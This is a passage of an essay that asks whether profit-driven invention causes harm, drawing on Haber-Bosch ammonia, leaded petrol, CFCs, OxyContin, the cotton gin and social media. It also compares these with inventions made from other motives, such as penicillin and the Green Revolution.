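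According to BASF, Bosch promised to supply the military with the saltpetre it needed for munitions. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* describes this "saltpetre promise" as technically a purchase guarantee from the military. BASF had wanted profit before the war and presumably still did, but its incentives changed because the state now offered subsidies and a guaranteed buyer.

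BASF kept the high-pressure process the same and added a stage to turn ammonia into nitric acid. The ammonia reacted with air over a catalyst to form nitric oxide, which took up more oxygen to become nitrogen dioxide. This dissolved in water to make the acid. Ostwald had patented a version of this method in 1902, and a German plant had been using it on coke-oven ammonia since 1908. BASF began producing concentrated nitric acid in May 1915. In 1916 it agreed to build a second ammonia factory at Leuna, in central Germany. By the end of the war the two factories were making 650 tonnes of ammonia a day, more than thirty times what Oppau made when it opened.

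Haber also worked for the state, and as a government officer he helped to arrange BASF's contract. He took up chemical weapons too, which had nothing to do with the ammonia process. Jeffrey Allan Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Haber, Fritz* records that Haber proposed and personally directed the first big chlorine attack, at Ypres on 22 April 1915. In November 1916 the War Ministry created a chemical section under him, and by 1917 his organisation employed about 150 academics and 1,300 other people. Haber never expressed regret for this work. His motive seems to have been patriotism, and in his farewell message to his institute in 1933 he was still proud of having served "humanity in peace, the fatherland in war".

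Haber earned money from ammonia throughout. After he and BASF fell out over how to calculate his 10% share, they settled on a royalty of up to 15 marks a tonne. The rate depended on whether BASF or a licensee made the ammonia, but not on whether it was used for shells or fertilizer.

After the war most of the ammonia went to farming again, and by 2008 about 80% of the nitrogen from the Haber-Bosch process went into fertiliser. The case shows that profit can lead a company both to feed people and to arm them. It cannot show how often profit has such opposite effects, especially since people retell the story partly because of the contrast. Acemoglu (2023), for instance, uses it in *Distorted Innovation* to illustrate how much the social value of innovations can differ.

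### How many people does it feed?

The geographer Vaclav Smil estimated that about 40% of the world's population depended on fertiliser for food at the end of the twentieth century. Erisman and colleagues got a similar result by asking how many people farms could have fed without Haber-Bosch nitrogen. They assumed that other improvements would have raised farm productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000, and attributed the rest of the increase to nitrogen. By their estimate, synthetic nitrogen fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48%, or about three billion people, in 2008.

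A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed 20% rise in productivity. The world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950, when farmers still used little synthetic fertiliser. If productivity had risen by 20% without the extra nitrogen, the same land could have fed 3 billion by 2000. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so roughly half depended on that nitrogen. If better seeds and machinery alone could have raised productivity by 50%, the share would fall to about 39%.

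Another study used long-term field experiments and national statistics, and attributed 30 to 50% of the increase in crop yields to nitrogen from mineral fertiliser. Johnson's 2022 book gives the same range for the share of people who depend on synthetic ammonia, but it relies on these same studies, so it is not independent support.

These figures don't measure how many people would starve without the process, because with less nitrogen, people might have farmed more land, eaten less meat or had fewer children. Meat takes more nitrogen to produce than plant food, and Erisman and colleagues describe nitrogen consumption in Europe and North America as a luxury, at a time when about 850 million people elsewhere were undernourished. Still, the process helps to feed billions of people, which is an enormous benefit.

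### Deaths and pollution

The estimate of deaths is much weaker. Erisman and colleagues link Haber-Bosch nitrogen to between 100 and 150 million deaths in armed conflicts during the twentieth century. They cite an online historical atlas and do not explain how they separated deaths from explosives from other deaths in war. A total this large probably includes many people who died of hunger and disease. Some explosives also contained nitrogen from other sources. The Allies could still buy Chilean nitrate throughout the First World War, so many of the shells that killed German soldiers were made without Haber-Bosch nitrogen. The figure is better read as an upper limit.

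The process also does harm when farmers use the fertiliser as BASF intended. In 2005 world agriculture used about 100 million tonnes of Haber-Bosch nitrogen, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes in crops, meat and dairy. Much of the rest escaped from farms. About 40% of the nitrogen that escapes turns back into harmless nitrogen gas, which wastes the energy used to fix it. The remainder pollutes the air and water, causes algal blooms along coasts, makes soils more acidic and helps to form fine particles that people breathe in.

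Emissions of ammonia and nitric oxide have risen about fivefold since pre-industrial times, and the flow of reactive nitrogen from land to coastal waters has doubled. Over large regions, more than 10 kilograms of nitrogen now fall on each hectare every year, compared with half a kilogram or less without human influence. Plants that thrive on the extra nitrogen crowd out others. The nitrogen may also help forests store carbon, though scientists disagree about how much.

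Farmers pay for fertiliser but usually not for the damage it does downstream, so they have little reason to prevent it. This damage is an externality, and neither BASF's wish for profit nor a wish to feed the world would have been enough to prevent it. Erisman and colleagues give no total for the damage, in money or lives, to compare with the benefit of the food.

### Would someone else have done it?

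Haber was one of several chemists close to a solution. Ostwald thought he had made ammonia from its elements in 1900, but Bosch showed that the result was wrong. Henri Le Châtelier patented a high-pressure method in 1901 and gave up after his apparatus exploded. Nernst made ammonia under pressure before Haber did, then abandoned the idea as impractical. Without Haber, someone else would probably have managed the laboratory synthesis within a few years.

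The factory was harder to replace. Travis writes that no other country could match the German achievement during the war, and that Germany's former enemies struggled to catch up afterwards. But there were other ways to fix nitrogen. Norwegian factories used electric arcs to combine nitrogen with oxygen, and several countries made calcium cyanamide, a fertiliser produced by heating calcium carbide in nitrogen. Both methods needed a great deal of electricity, and together they supplied only about 5% of the world's fixed nitrogen in 1913.

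Without Haber and BASF, farmers would probably have paid more for fertiliser for some years, perhaps a decade or two. But the world would probably have had cheap synthetic ammonia by 2008. The three billion people fed that year show how valuable the technology is, but most would probably have had fertiliser from another inventor's process. For the same reason, fewer of the later war deaths can be traced to Haber's invention.

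### Would Germany have run out of explosives?

The First World War is a harder case, because it began less than a year after Oppau opened, before any rival had time to catch up. DPMA, the German patent office, states that without BASF's ammonia the German army would soon have been defenceless. It also puts BASF's output for munitions at over 500,000 tonnes of ammonia a year. If Travis's numbers are right, that figure is too high, because output at the end of the war was 650 tonnes a day, or less than 240,000 tonnes a year.

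Germany had other sources of nitrogen. It captured more than 20,000 tonnes of saltpetre at Antwerp, and its companies held their own stocks. The dye company Hoechst, the country's main producer of concentrated nitric acid at the start of the war, increasingly used ammonia from cyanamide. In March 1915 the government ordered new cyanamide factories. Travis describes munitions production as heavily reliant on cyanamide even after BASF began making nitric acid. By the end of the war Germany was producing cyanamide at a rate of almost 600,000 tonnes a year, which would contain at least 120,000 tonnes of nitrogen.

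Coke ovens and gasworks could also have supplied nitrogen. In late 1914 the army thought it needed at least 12,000 tonnes of explosives a month. A year's supply, if all of it had been TNT, would have contained about 27,000 tonnes of nitrogen. German farms and industry had used 92,000 tonnes of nitrogen from gasworks ammonia in 1913, so there was enough in principle, even with considerable waste. But Germany would have had to build plants to convert the ammonia into nitric acid, and every tonne sent to the army would have been lost to farming.

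BASF's contribution grew during the war. In 1916 the army's new leaders demanded that industry double or even triple war production, and by 1918, according to *Haber, Fritz*, synthetic ammonia was the main source of nitric acid for German munitions. Germany could probably have fought through 1915 without it. But to keep up the much heavier fighting of 1917 and 1918 without it, the government would have had to build cyanamide plants even faster or take more nitrogen from farms, when the blockade had already left many Germans hungry.

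## When has the pursuit of profit produced harmful technologies?

Leaded petrol is easier to judge than synthetic ammonia, which has caused pollution and been used in war but also provides food for billions of people. Leaded petrol solved a real problem, but other fuels could have solved much of it without spreading lead, and the companies behind it received warnings before they began selling it.

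### Engine knock

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses fuel and air, a spark lights the mixture, and the flame should spread evenly across the cylinder. Knock happens when part of the mixture explodes on its own before the flame reaches it. The shock makes a pinging noise and can break piston rings or melt pistons. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon but also makes knock more likely, so early carmakers often kept compression low, which wasted fuel, as Smil (2023) explains in *Hitting the Books*.

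Charles Kettering, who became head of research at General Motors (GM), had a personal interest in engine knock because many drivers blamed the noise on the electric starter he had invented. He also feared that American oil would run out in about fifteen years, and thought cars with higher-compression engines could go twice as far on a gallon.

From 1916 his engineer Thomas Midgley tested substances that might stop knock. Some, such as alcohol and benzene, worked only if they made up a large part of the fuel, typically 10 to 50%. Others worked in tiny amounts but were corrosive, expensive or foul-smelling. On 9 December 1921 Midgley's team tried tetraethyl lead, which a German chemist had first made in the 1850s. Two or three grams per gallon, a penny's worth, stopped the test engine's knock.

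### Why GM chose lead over alcohol

Two months earlier, Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton, Ohio, to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30% alcohol. He told engineers there that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In May 1922, when he already had the lead additive, he still called alcohol "the fuel of the future".

Smil notes that alcohol had drawbacks: it cost more than petrol, was in short supply and came mostly from food crops. One of GM's researchers calculated that replacing all petrol with alcohol would take 46% of America's foodstuffs. Midgley said that making it from straw and corn stalks would cost $2 a gallon. Prohibition, which began in 1920, made alcohol hard to get even for experiments. But Smil cites estimates from the time that a 20% blend would have used only about 9% of American grain and sugar crops.

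The Nation (2000), in a fiercely critical history, adds that GM could not patent alcohol, which is nearly right. Midgley applied to patent one blend of alcohol and petrol in 1920, as Kovarik (1994) records in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*. But a patent on one recipe would have been easy to work around, and anyone with a still could make the main ingredient. The patent on tetraethyl lead let GM collect money on every gallon treated with it. In March 1923 Midgley told Kettering they could count on at least 20% of the market, at three cents a gallon. That would have brought in about $36 million a year, according to a calculation in *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005).

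The prospect of profit best explains why GM backed lead as an antiknock additive, although it did not start the search for one. Lead was so cheap that it might have been chosen even without a patent. None of the people who made, sold or bought the fuel had to pay for the harm caused by lead in the exhaust.

### What the makers knew

GM and the chemical company DuPont knew from the start that the pure additive was deadly. In March 1922 Pierre du Pont, then president of GM, wrote to his brother Irénée, who ran DuPont, that it was "very poisonous if absorbed through the skin". DuPont owned about a third of GM and was to make the additive.

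The companies also received warnings about exhaust. In October 1922 a laboratory director at the US Public Health Service called the additive a "serious menace to public health" and predicted that lead dust would hang over busy roads. Experts at Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to Midgley with similar concerns. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Within weeks he had to stop work because of lead poisoning. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton in February 1923.

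A DuPont worker died in September 1923, and two GM workers died the following spring. GM set up a medical committee, which delivered a very cautious report in August 1924. Irénée du Pont wrote that he was "not disturbed by the severity of the findings". He argued that nitroglycerine was more dangerous to make and that cars would release much less lead than old paint did.

That same month GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. Standard had a new manufacturing process that saved about a twentieth of a cent per gallon of petrol but needed higher temperatures and pressures. Standard designed, built and opened a plant at Bayway, New Jersey, in less than three months. Workers opened the reaction vessels by hand and pushed the steaming lead sludge through a grate with shovels and boots. DuPont's engineers visited in September and were shocked,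 but Standard dismissed their warnings. In late October five workers died after violent hallucinations, and more than forty others went to hospital.

DuPont insisted on a closed system for its version of the process, but four more of its workers died that winter. DuPont's internal history later recorded seventeen deaths across the three companies.

Commercial pressure contributed to these deaths. Irénée du Pont had told his technical director to treat the project "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over competitors. GM's patent already kept out other makers of tetraethyl lead, so Kovarik concludes that du Pont was worried about other ways of stopping engine knock.

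### The defence they offered

After the Bayway deaths, New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. The companies blamed the deaths on the workers' carelessness and pointed out that petrol contained only about one part of the additive in a thousand. They added that more than 10,000 filling stations had sold the fuel with no reports of illness among the public. They also cited animal tests by the US Bureau of Mines, which called the danger from lead in the streets "seemingly remote". But GM had paid for those tests, and its contract required the bureau to submit its reports for approval. Critics including Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and kept lead dust from building up.

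The companies' main argument for tetraethyl lead was that nothing else would prevent engine knock. In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that it was the only material known to science that could do so. At a federal hearing in May, Frank Howard of Standard Oil called it an "apparent gift of God". Both men knew of alternatives. Midgley had written about benzene and alcohol in 1922, and four months after the hearing Howard told Kettering that benzene blends were "equal or superior" at preventing knock. That summer GM announced its own fuel containing benzene and alcohol.

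The companies had a better case on the health effects of exhaust, because nobody had yet measured lead levels in the streets. A federal committee of medical experts examined tests on drivers and garage workers, which showed some damage to red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban. It estimated the public's exposure from a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which seemed to show that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. The committee warned that wider use might be more dangerous and asked for the research to continue, but the government let it lapse.

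In a speech in April 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so slowly that almost every driver would be using the fuel by the time anyone noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). By the late 1930s, nearly 90% of American petrol contained lead.

In 1926 nobody had proved that leaded gasoline was poisoning the public, but its makers had been warned of the danger and knew that drivers had alternatives.

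### Forty years of industry research

For the next four decades, most research on the hazards of lead came from a laboratory that the industry funded. Its director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical director. He taught that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain threshold. After experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years, he put that threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. American doctors are now supposed to act when a child's level reaches 3.5.

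Kehoe based his idea of a normal lead level on people who already had a lot of lead in their bodies. The geochemist Clair Patterson discovered this while trying to date the Earth, because lead contamination kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he argued that ordinary people carried far more lead than was natural. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* estimates 0.016 micrograms for people before industry. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost research funding, and people from the oil industry pressed his university to dismiss him. In the 1970s Herbert Needleman measured lead in children's teeth and found that children with more lead did worse at school.

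Profit did more to prolong the harm from leaded gasoline than to start it. In 1922, Midgley may have believed that the exhaust was safe. By the 1960s, Ethyl had a business to protect and had paid for most of the evidence that the exhaust was safe.

### How leaded petrol ended

Commercial interests also helped remove lead from petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cars to emit 90% less of several other pollutants, and GM thought the catalytic converter was the best way to meet this requirement. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so GM now had a good reason to want it out of petrol. GM also had little reason to defend lead, because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

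Regulators had more trouble making the case on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how the official who drafted the first proposal, in 1972, struggled to find scientists who would support it in public. Ethyl challenged the resulting rules and won in 1974, but lost in 1976, when the full appeals court held that the government could act without proof of actual harm. Gasoline contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973, and by 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. Young children's average blood lead level fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

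Ethyl and a British company, Octel, kept selling the lead additive in poorer countries. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, every country has now removed lead from car petrol.

### Counting the damage

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how much lead had lowered Americans' intelligence. They used blood tests from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, when there were no national tests, they inferred blood levels from the amount of leaded petrol sold. They then applied published estimates of how many IQ points a child loses at each level.

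By this method, Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. Those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9. One person might not notice a six-point loss, but if IQs follow the usual bell curve, lowering everyone's by that much raises the share of people below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, from 2.3% to 5.5%.

These figures include lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, though McFarland and colleagues describe petrol as the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The losses for people born before the mid-1970s are less certain because they depend on the inferred levels.

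Estimates of deaths vary much more. The Nation cites a 1985 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency that found lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year. The UN Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year worldwide. At the American rate, the worldwide total would be only about 150,000 deaths a year.

Whatever the exact toll, the harm from leaded gasoline far outweighed its benefits. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that phasing it out would save more than ten times as much in health care as it would cost to switch to other ways of preventing engine knock.

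### Patents reward benefits but do not charge for harms

GM's patent gave it a share of what leaded petrol was worth to drivers, but did not make it pay for the lead they breathed in. Lee (2022) argues in *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* that patent law in general lets inventors keep more of an invention's benefit but does not make them pay when the invention hurts someone.

Lee contrasts owning a patent with owning land. A landowner who overgrazes a field loses the value of the grass, so he has a reason to look after it. He can bargain with a neighbour who dislikes his plans, and if he fills her house with smoke, she can sue him for nuisance. These restraints don't work well for patents. People cannot use up an idea, and a patent lasts only twenty years, so its owner has a reason to exploit it quickly. An invention may also affect millions of people, who cannot all bargain with the patent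 owner, and a patent imposes no duty to avoid harming them. Lee concludes that patents probably encourage too much invention, the wrong mix of inventions and less careful designs.

Patents can limit the use of a harmful product, because an owner may restrict supply to keep the price up. Ethyl first sold its lead additive for gasoline through exclusive contracts with a few oil companies, and leaded gasoline became almost universal only after Ethyl dropped those contracts.

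Lee thinks patent offices can do little to prevent harmful inventions. They grant patents before anyone knows how people will use an invention, they lack the expertise to judge its social effects, and they cannot regulate particular uses. He proposes only that some applicants should have to disclose possible harms. He argues that society must rely mainly on other kinds of law, such as environmental rules, drug regulation, taxes and tort law, which lets injured people sue. Lee does not want the law to charge for every harm, since a better product always hurts the makers of the old one.

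How well this works depends on whether those other laws can recognise the harm in time, and on whom they protect.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley was also central to developing the refrigerant Freon, as Leslie describes in *Business History Review*. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people if they leaked. GM, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, wanted a safer refrigerant. In 1928 Midgley's team found a chlorofluorocarbon, or CFC, that did not burn and was barely toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it.

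CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, but this also lets them survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, warned that ultraviolet light would break them up there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

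Profit was incidental to the original mistake of introducing Freon. Nobody in 1928 knew that it would damage the ozone layer, and a charity that wanted safer kitchens would have welcomed it too. Lee's proposed requirement to disclose possible harms would not have helped, because Midgley did not know about this one.

After 1974 commercial interests did matter. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them if the evidence showed they were dangerous. But it opposed new limits, and it cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it began to support international limits. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve production of the main CFCs. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

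In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the substitutes would be more expensive and fewer companies could make them. Customers would not pay extra for substitutes while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed a rule that also applied to its foreign rivals.

The science was also changing, and in 1985 British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But DuPont changed its position before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the hole, which suggests that the prospect of regulation and new sales played a large part. According to a 2022 assessment for the UN, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

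### OxyContin

Drug regulators, who are supposed to catch dangerous products before they go on sale, approved Purdue Pharma's painkiller OxyContin in 1995. It released the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. According to its original label, this slow release "is believed to reduce" the risk of abuse. Purdue's sales staff went further and told doctors that the drug was less addictive than other opioids. But users could crush a tablet and get the whole dose at once. Patients had no way of checking how addictive the drug was, so its safety was a hidden quality.

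*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell, 2022) uses differences in state prescribing rules to measure the effect of OxyContin's launch. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe drugs like OxyContin on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Purdue's internal documents, which courts later unsealed, show that the company saw these forms as a serious obstacle to sales and suggest that it marketed the drug less in those states.

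In the years after the launch, the five states received less than half as much OxyContin per person as the others. Their overdose death rates were higher than the other states' before 1996 but lower soon afterwards, and their deaths were still growing more slowly twenty years later. The five states differ from the rest in other ways, but it is hard to think of another way that would have reversed the pattern just after the launch.

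Purdue's pursuit of profit caused much of the harm done by its slow-release oxycodone. The drug helps some patients in severe pain, and it would have done far less damage if Purdue had sold it cautiously for their use. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* puts the cost of the opioid crisis to the US economy at $631 billion between 2015 and 2018, most of which fell on people other than the manufacturers and distributors.

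Lawsuits and regulation came late. A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and agreed with three of its executives to pay more than $600 million, but OxyContin sales continued. In 2010 Purdue introduced a tablet that was harder to crush, and many people who were already addicted switched to heroin. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that the new tablet did not reduce total deaths from heroin and other opioids. The tablet also helped Purdue's business, because in 2013 regulators refused to allow generic copies of the old version.

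### The cotton gin

In the southern United States of the 1790s, the law was a cause of the harm. The only cotton that most land there could grow was short-staple, whose sticky seeds took so long to remove that one person might clean a pound in a day. Eli Whitney's gin, patented in 1794, pulled the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds and could clean about fifty pounds a day. Whitney told his father that it would save labour without putting anyone out of work.

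The cotton gin made cleaning cotton so cheap that planters wanted many more people to grow and pick it. Higher demand for labour tends to raise the wages of free workers, but under slavery the gain went to the owners. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860, and traders and planters forced roughly a million of them to move to the cotton lands further south and west. British mills also contributed by buying far more cotton, but planters could not have met that demand by cleaning it by hand.

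Whitney's desire to profit from the cotton gin had little effect on the spread of slavery. He and his partner tried to charge planters two-fifths of the cotton they cleaned, but planters copied the machine. If he had given it away, slavery would have expanded at least as fast. The planters' profits had a large effect, but they depended on laws that let one person own another. Enslaved people had almost no right to sue, so tort law could not make anyone pay for the harm. By 1860 slaveholders had about $3 billion invested in human beings, and they went to war to protect that investment.

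### Social media

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that many people use social media only because others do. So the fact that people choose to use it, and can stop whenever they like, doesn't show that it does them little harm.

"When Product Markets Become Collective Traps: The Case of Social Media" describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students said how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When asked about having the other participating students at their university leave with them, users would on average pay $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Some of the choices could actually be carried out, which gave students a reason to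 answer honestly.

The two TikTok answers are consistent. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to an average user. Being on TikTok with everyone else is then worth −$28, and being the only one off it is worth −$87 (−$28 − $59). Each student is better off staying on TikTok while the others do, even though the average user would prefer that nobody had the app. About 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

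This is a problem for measuring a technology's benefits by consumer surplus. The usual method would count the $59 as a gain to the user, because it compares being on TikTok with being left out. However, the study covers only students and a single month, and does not show what older people, or people who depend on these platforms for work, would choose.

A popular platform run by a charity could create the same trap, since people who stayed off it would be left out. But companies that sell advertising earn more when people spend more time on their apps, so they have little reason to make leaving easier. There is also no obvious person to sue, since each user adds only slightly to the pressure on everyone else. One solution is for many people to leave together. Since December 2025 Australia has required the largest platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, a rule that Meta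 and TikTok opposed before it passed.

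## Do inventions made for other reasons turn out better?

The damage done by leaded petrol and OxyContin counts against the profit motive only if inventions made for other reasons tend to turn out better. Many inventors say they have motives other than profit. Of the 710 inventors in a survey Joseph Rossman published in 1931, 193 gave love of inventing as a reason, 189 a desire to improve, and 167 financial gain.

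In *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions*, the economist Machlup (1962) called the first two groups "amateurs, sportsmen, and idealists". That description is generous, because a "desire to improve" might mean a wish to improve the world or only a particular machine, and 265 of the 710 made their living from inventing.

### Which motives go with more inventions?

Later surveys found similar results. *Inventors and invention processes in Europe* (Giuri, Mariani and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of the inventors of 9,017 European patents from the mid-1990s, who rated six motives from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Improving their employer's performance averaged 4.0, and the satisfaction of showing that something was technically possible averaged 3.9. Prestige scored 3.4, money 3.1, career prospects 3.0 and better working conditions 2.6. The list did not include benefiting the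 public, so the survey doesn't show how much inventors cared about it. About 93% of the patents came from businesses, so most of these inventors worked for companies that wanted to make money, even if the technical challenge was what motivated them personally.

In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) asked whether people with different motives invent different amounts, using a US government survey of 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who did research for companies. In 2001, each person rated how much seven things mattered in a job, on a scale from 1 to 4. Intellectual challenge ranked first at 3.75, and salary ranked third at 3.49. Contributing to society ranked last, but still scored high at 3.25.

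In 2003 the same people reported how many US patents they had applied for in the previous five years. Sauermann and Cohen compared people with similar training, experience and types of work. Those who scored about half a point higher on challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications, and those who scored about half a point higher on salary had 16% more. Wanting to contribute to society made no measurable difference.

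The number of hours people worked had a large effect on their productivity, but accounting for it hardly changed the results for motives. Sauermann and Cohen suspect that motives affect productivity through which problems people choose and how they think about them.

The pattern may differ in universities. Lab Manager's *Why Academic Scientists Engage in Commercial Activities* summarises a study of more than 2,000 American academics, in which social impact and intellectual challenge seemed to motivate commercial work more than money did.

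Patent counts don't measure whether the inventions did any good. Thomas Midgley's lead additive and refrigerant would both have counted as successes, though both proved harmful. A scientist who cares about society might also produce fewer patents because she works on problems that nobody would pay to solve.

### Can we believe what inventors say?

People may give the answers that make them look best. Giuri and colleagues admit that the inventors they surveyed might have played down money, or praised their employer in case the employer saw the form. They reply that such inventors had no reason to score personal satisfaction so highly. But saying you love a hard problem is also flattering, so the reply is only partly convincing.

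This is less of a problem for Sauermann and Cohen, because they compared people with one another, and the comparison would still work if everyone exaggerated their idealism by the same amount. Contributing to society and enjoying a challenge both sound admirable, but only enjoying a challenge was associated with more patents, which is hard to explain by people wanting to look good. The answers were also fairly stable, with 77% of people giving challenge the same score two years later.

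Inventors may also be wrong about their own motives. In *Inventors and Money-Makers*, Taussig (1915) looked for motives in the biographies of famous inventors and concluded that almost all men deceive themselves with conventional phrases. Samuel Morse believed he was carrying out God's designs with the telegraph, but he guarded his patent rights and hoped for a fortune. Robert Fulton wrote that money had been "some inducement" to build his steamboat, but that he took far more pleasure in what it would do for his country. Taussig thought Fulton was sincere, even though Fulton had earlier bargained hard to sell the British Admiralty his plans for submarines and torpedoes.

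### Why curious inventors work for profit-seeking firms

Taussig believed that people have an instinct to contrive things, and that in some it is so strong that they would invent no matter what they lost by it. Thomas Edison put the fortune from his electrical inventions into extracting iron from poor New Jersey ore, and lost all of it. When a friend told him that the shares he had sold would have been worth over four million dollars by then, he thought for a moment, then cheered up and said, "we had a hell of a good time spending it".

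Machlup points out that most inventors could not spend much time inventing if it didn't pay. A firm provides wages and equipment, and can also provide judgement. James Watt found perfecting and installing steam engines irksome, and Taussig thought that only the partnership with Boulton and the money it brought kept Watt at it. In old age Watt spent years in his garret working on a machine for copying sculpture.

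The prospect of being paid also affects what inventors work on. Edison's first invention let legislators vote by pressing a button. An experienced congressman told him that nothing could be less welcome, because slow votes helped the minority block bills. Edison then decided to invent only things that people wanted.

Taussig thought the profit motive's influence on invention was mostly good, because people usually profit by supplying what others want. But drivers also wanted leaded petrol, which was toxic, and General Motors chose it over alcohol mainly for profit. If a firm controls an invention's budget and sales, the inventor's own motive may have little effect on what reaches the public.

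Some inventors give their work away. Taussig mentions a university professor who devised an accurate way to measure the butterfat in milk. He could have made a handsome income from a patent, but he published the method freely, saying this was part of his duty as a public servant. Dairies all over the world adopted it. Taussig called this noble and said we use that word because such acts are rare. The professor's salary must also have made it easier to give up the patent income.

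### Gatling's gun

Richard Gatling said he had a humane reason for inventing his rapid-firing gun, which he patented in 1862. In an 1877 letter, he recalled watching soldiers leave for the American Civil War and come back wounded, sick or dead, and said most of the deaths were from disease. He reasoned that if one man with a machine could do the fighting of a hundred, the gun would largely "supersede the necessity of large armies", and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

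The gun had no such effect. Generals used rapid-firing guns for more firepower, and European armies kept growing until 1914. Eli Whitney had made much the same mistake about how much labour his cotton gin would save.

It isn't clear how humane Gatling's motive was. He wrote the letter fifteen years after the patent, when he had good reason to present his gun favorably. He had also set up a company to sell it. Even if he meant what he wrote, his good intentions didn't make the forecast accurate.

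### Penicillin

In 1928, at a London hospital, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould was killing his bacteria. He could not purify the substance responsible, and for a decade few people pursued it. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford, with money from the Medical Research Council and the Rockefeller Foundation. In May 1940 their team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them, and by the next morning the four untreated mice were dead.

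Florey later denied that his team had worked on penicillin to save lives. He said that the thought of suffering humanity had never crossed their minds, and that the work had been an "interesting scientific exercise".

The Oxford team could make only tiny amounts of penicillin, and their first patient, a policeman, began to recover in 1941 but died after the supply ran out. Florey took the mould to the United States, where scientists at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Illinois found ways to grow much more of it. The US government wanted penicillin for wounded soldiers, so it coordinated the research and helped to pay for factories. Pfizer, Merck and other companies worked out how to mass-produce the drug, and they expected to sell it after the war. A dose cost about $20 in 1943 and about 55 cents in 1946.

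Academic curiosity, military need and profit each contributed something different to penicillin. The companies depended on academic research for a drug to make, and far fewer patients would have received it in the 1940s if the companies had not produced it.

### The Green Revolution and Bangladesh's wells

The best case for philanthropy is probably the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a programme to improve Mexico's crops. Norman Borlaug, who joined it in 1944, bred wheat with short, stiff stalks that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations also paid for a rice institute in the Philippines, which released a similar rice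 in 1966.

Farmers could save and replant seed from the new wheat and rice, unlike seed from hybrid corn, so a seed company would have had much less reason to develop these crops.

The foundations had political as well as charitable motives, since many American officials and philanthropists believed that hunger led to communism. The head of the US aid agency popularised the name "Green Revolution" in 1968 by contrasting it with a red one. The new crops needed a lot of water and fertiliser, which lowered water tables in places such as Punjab and added to nitrogen pollution. But the benefits of the extra food almost certainly far outweighed the damage.

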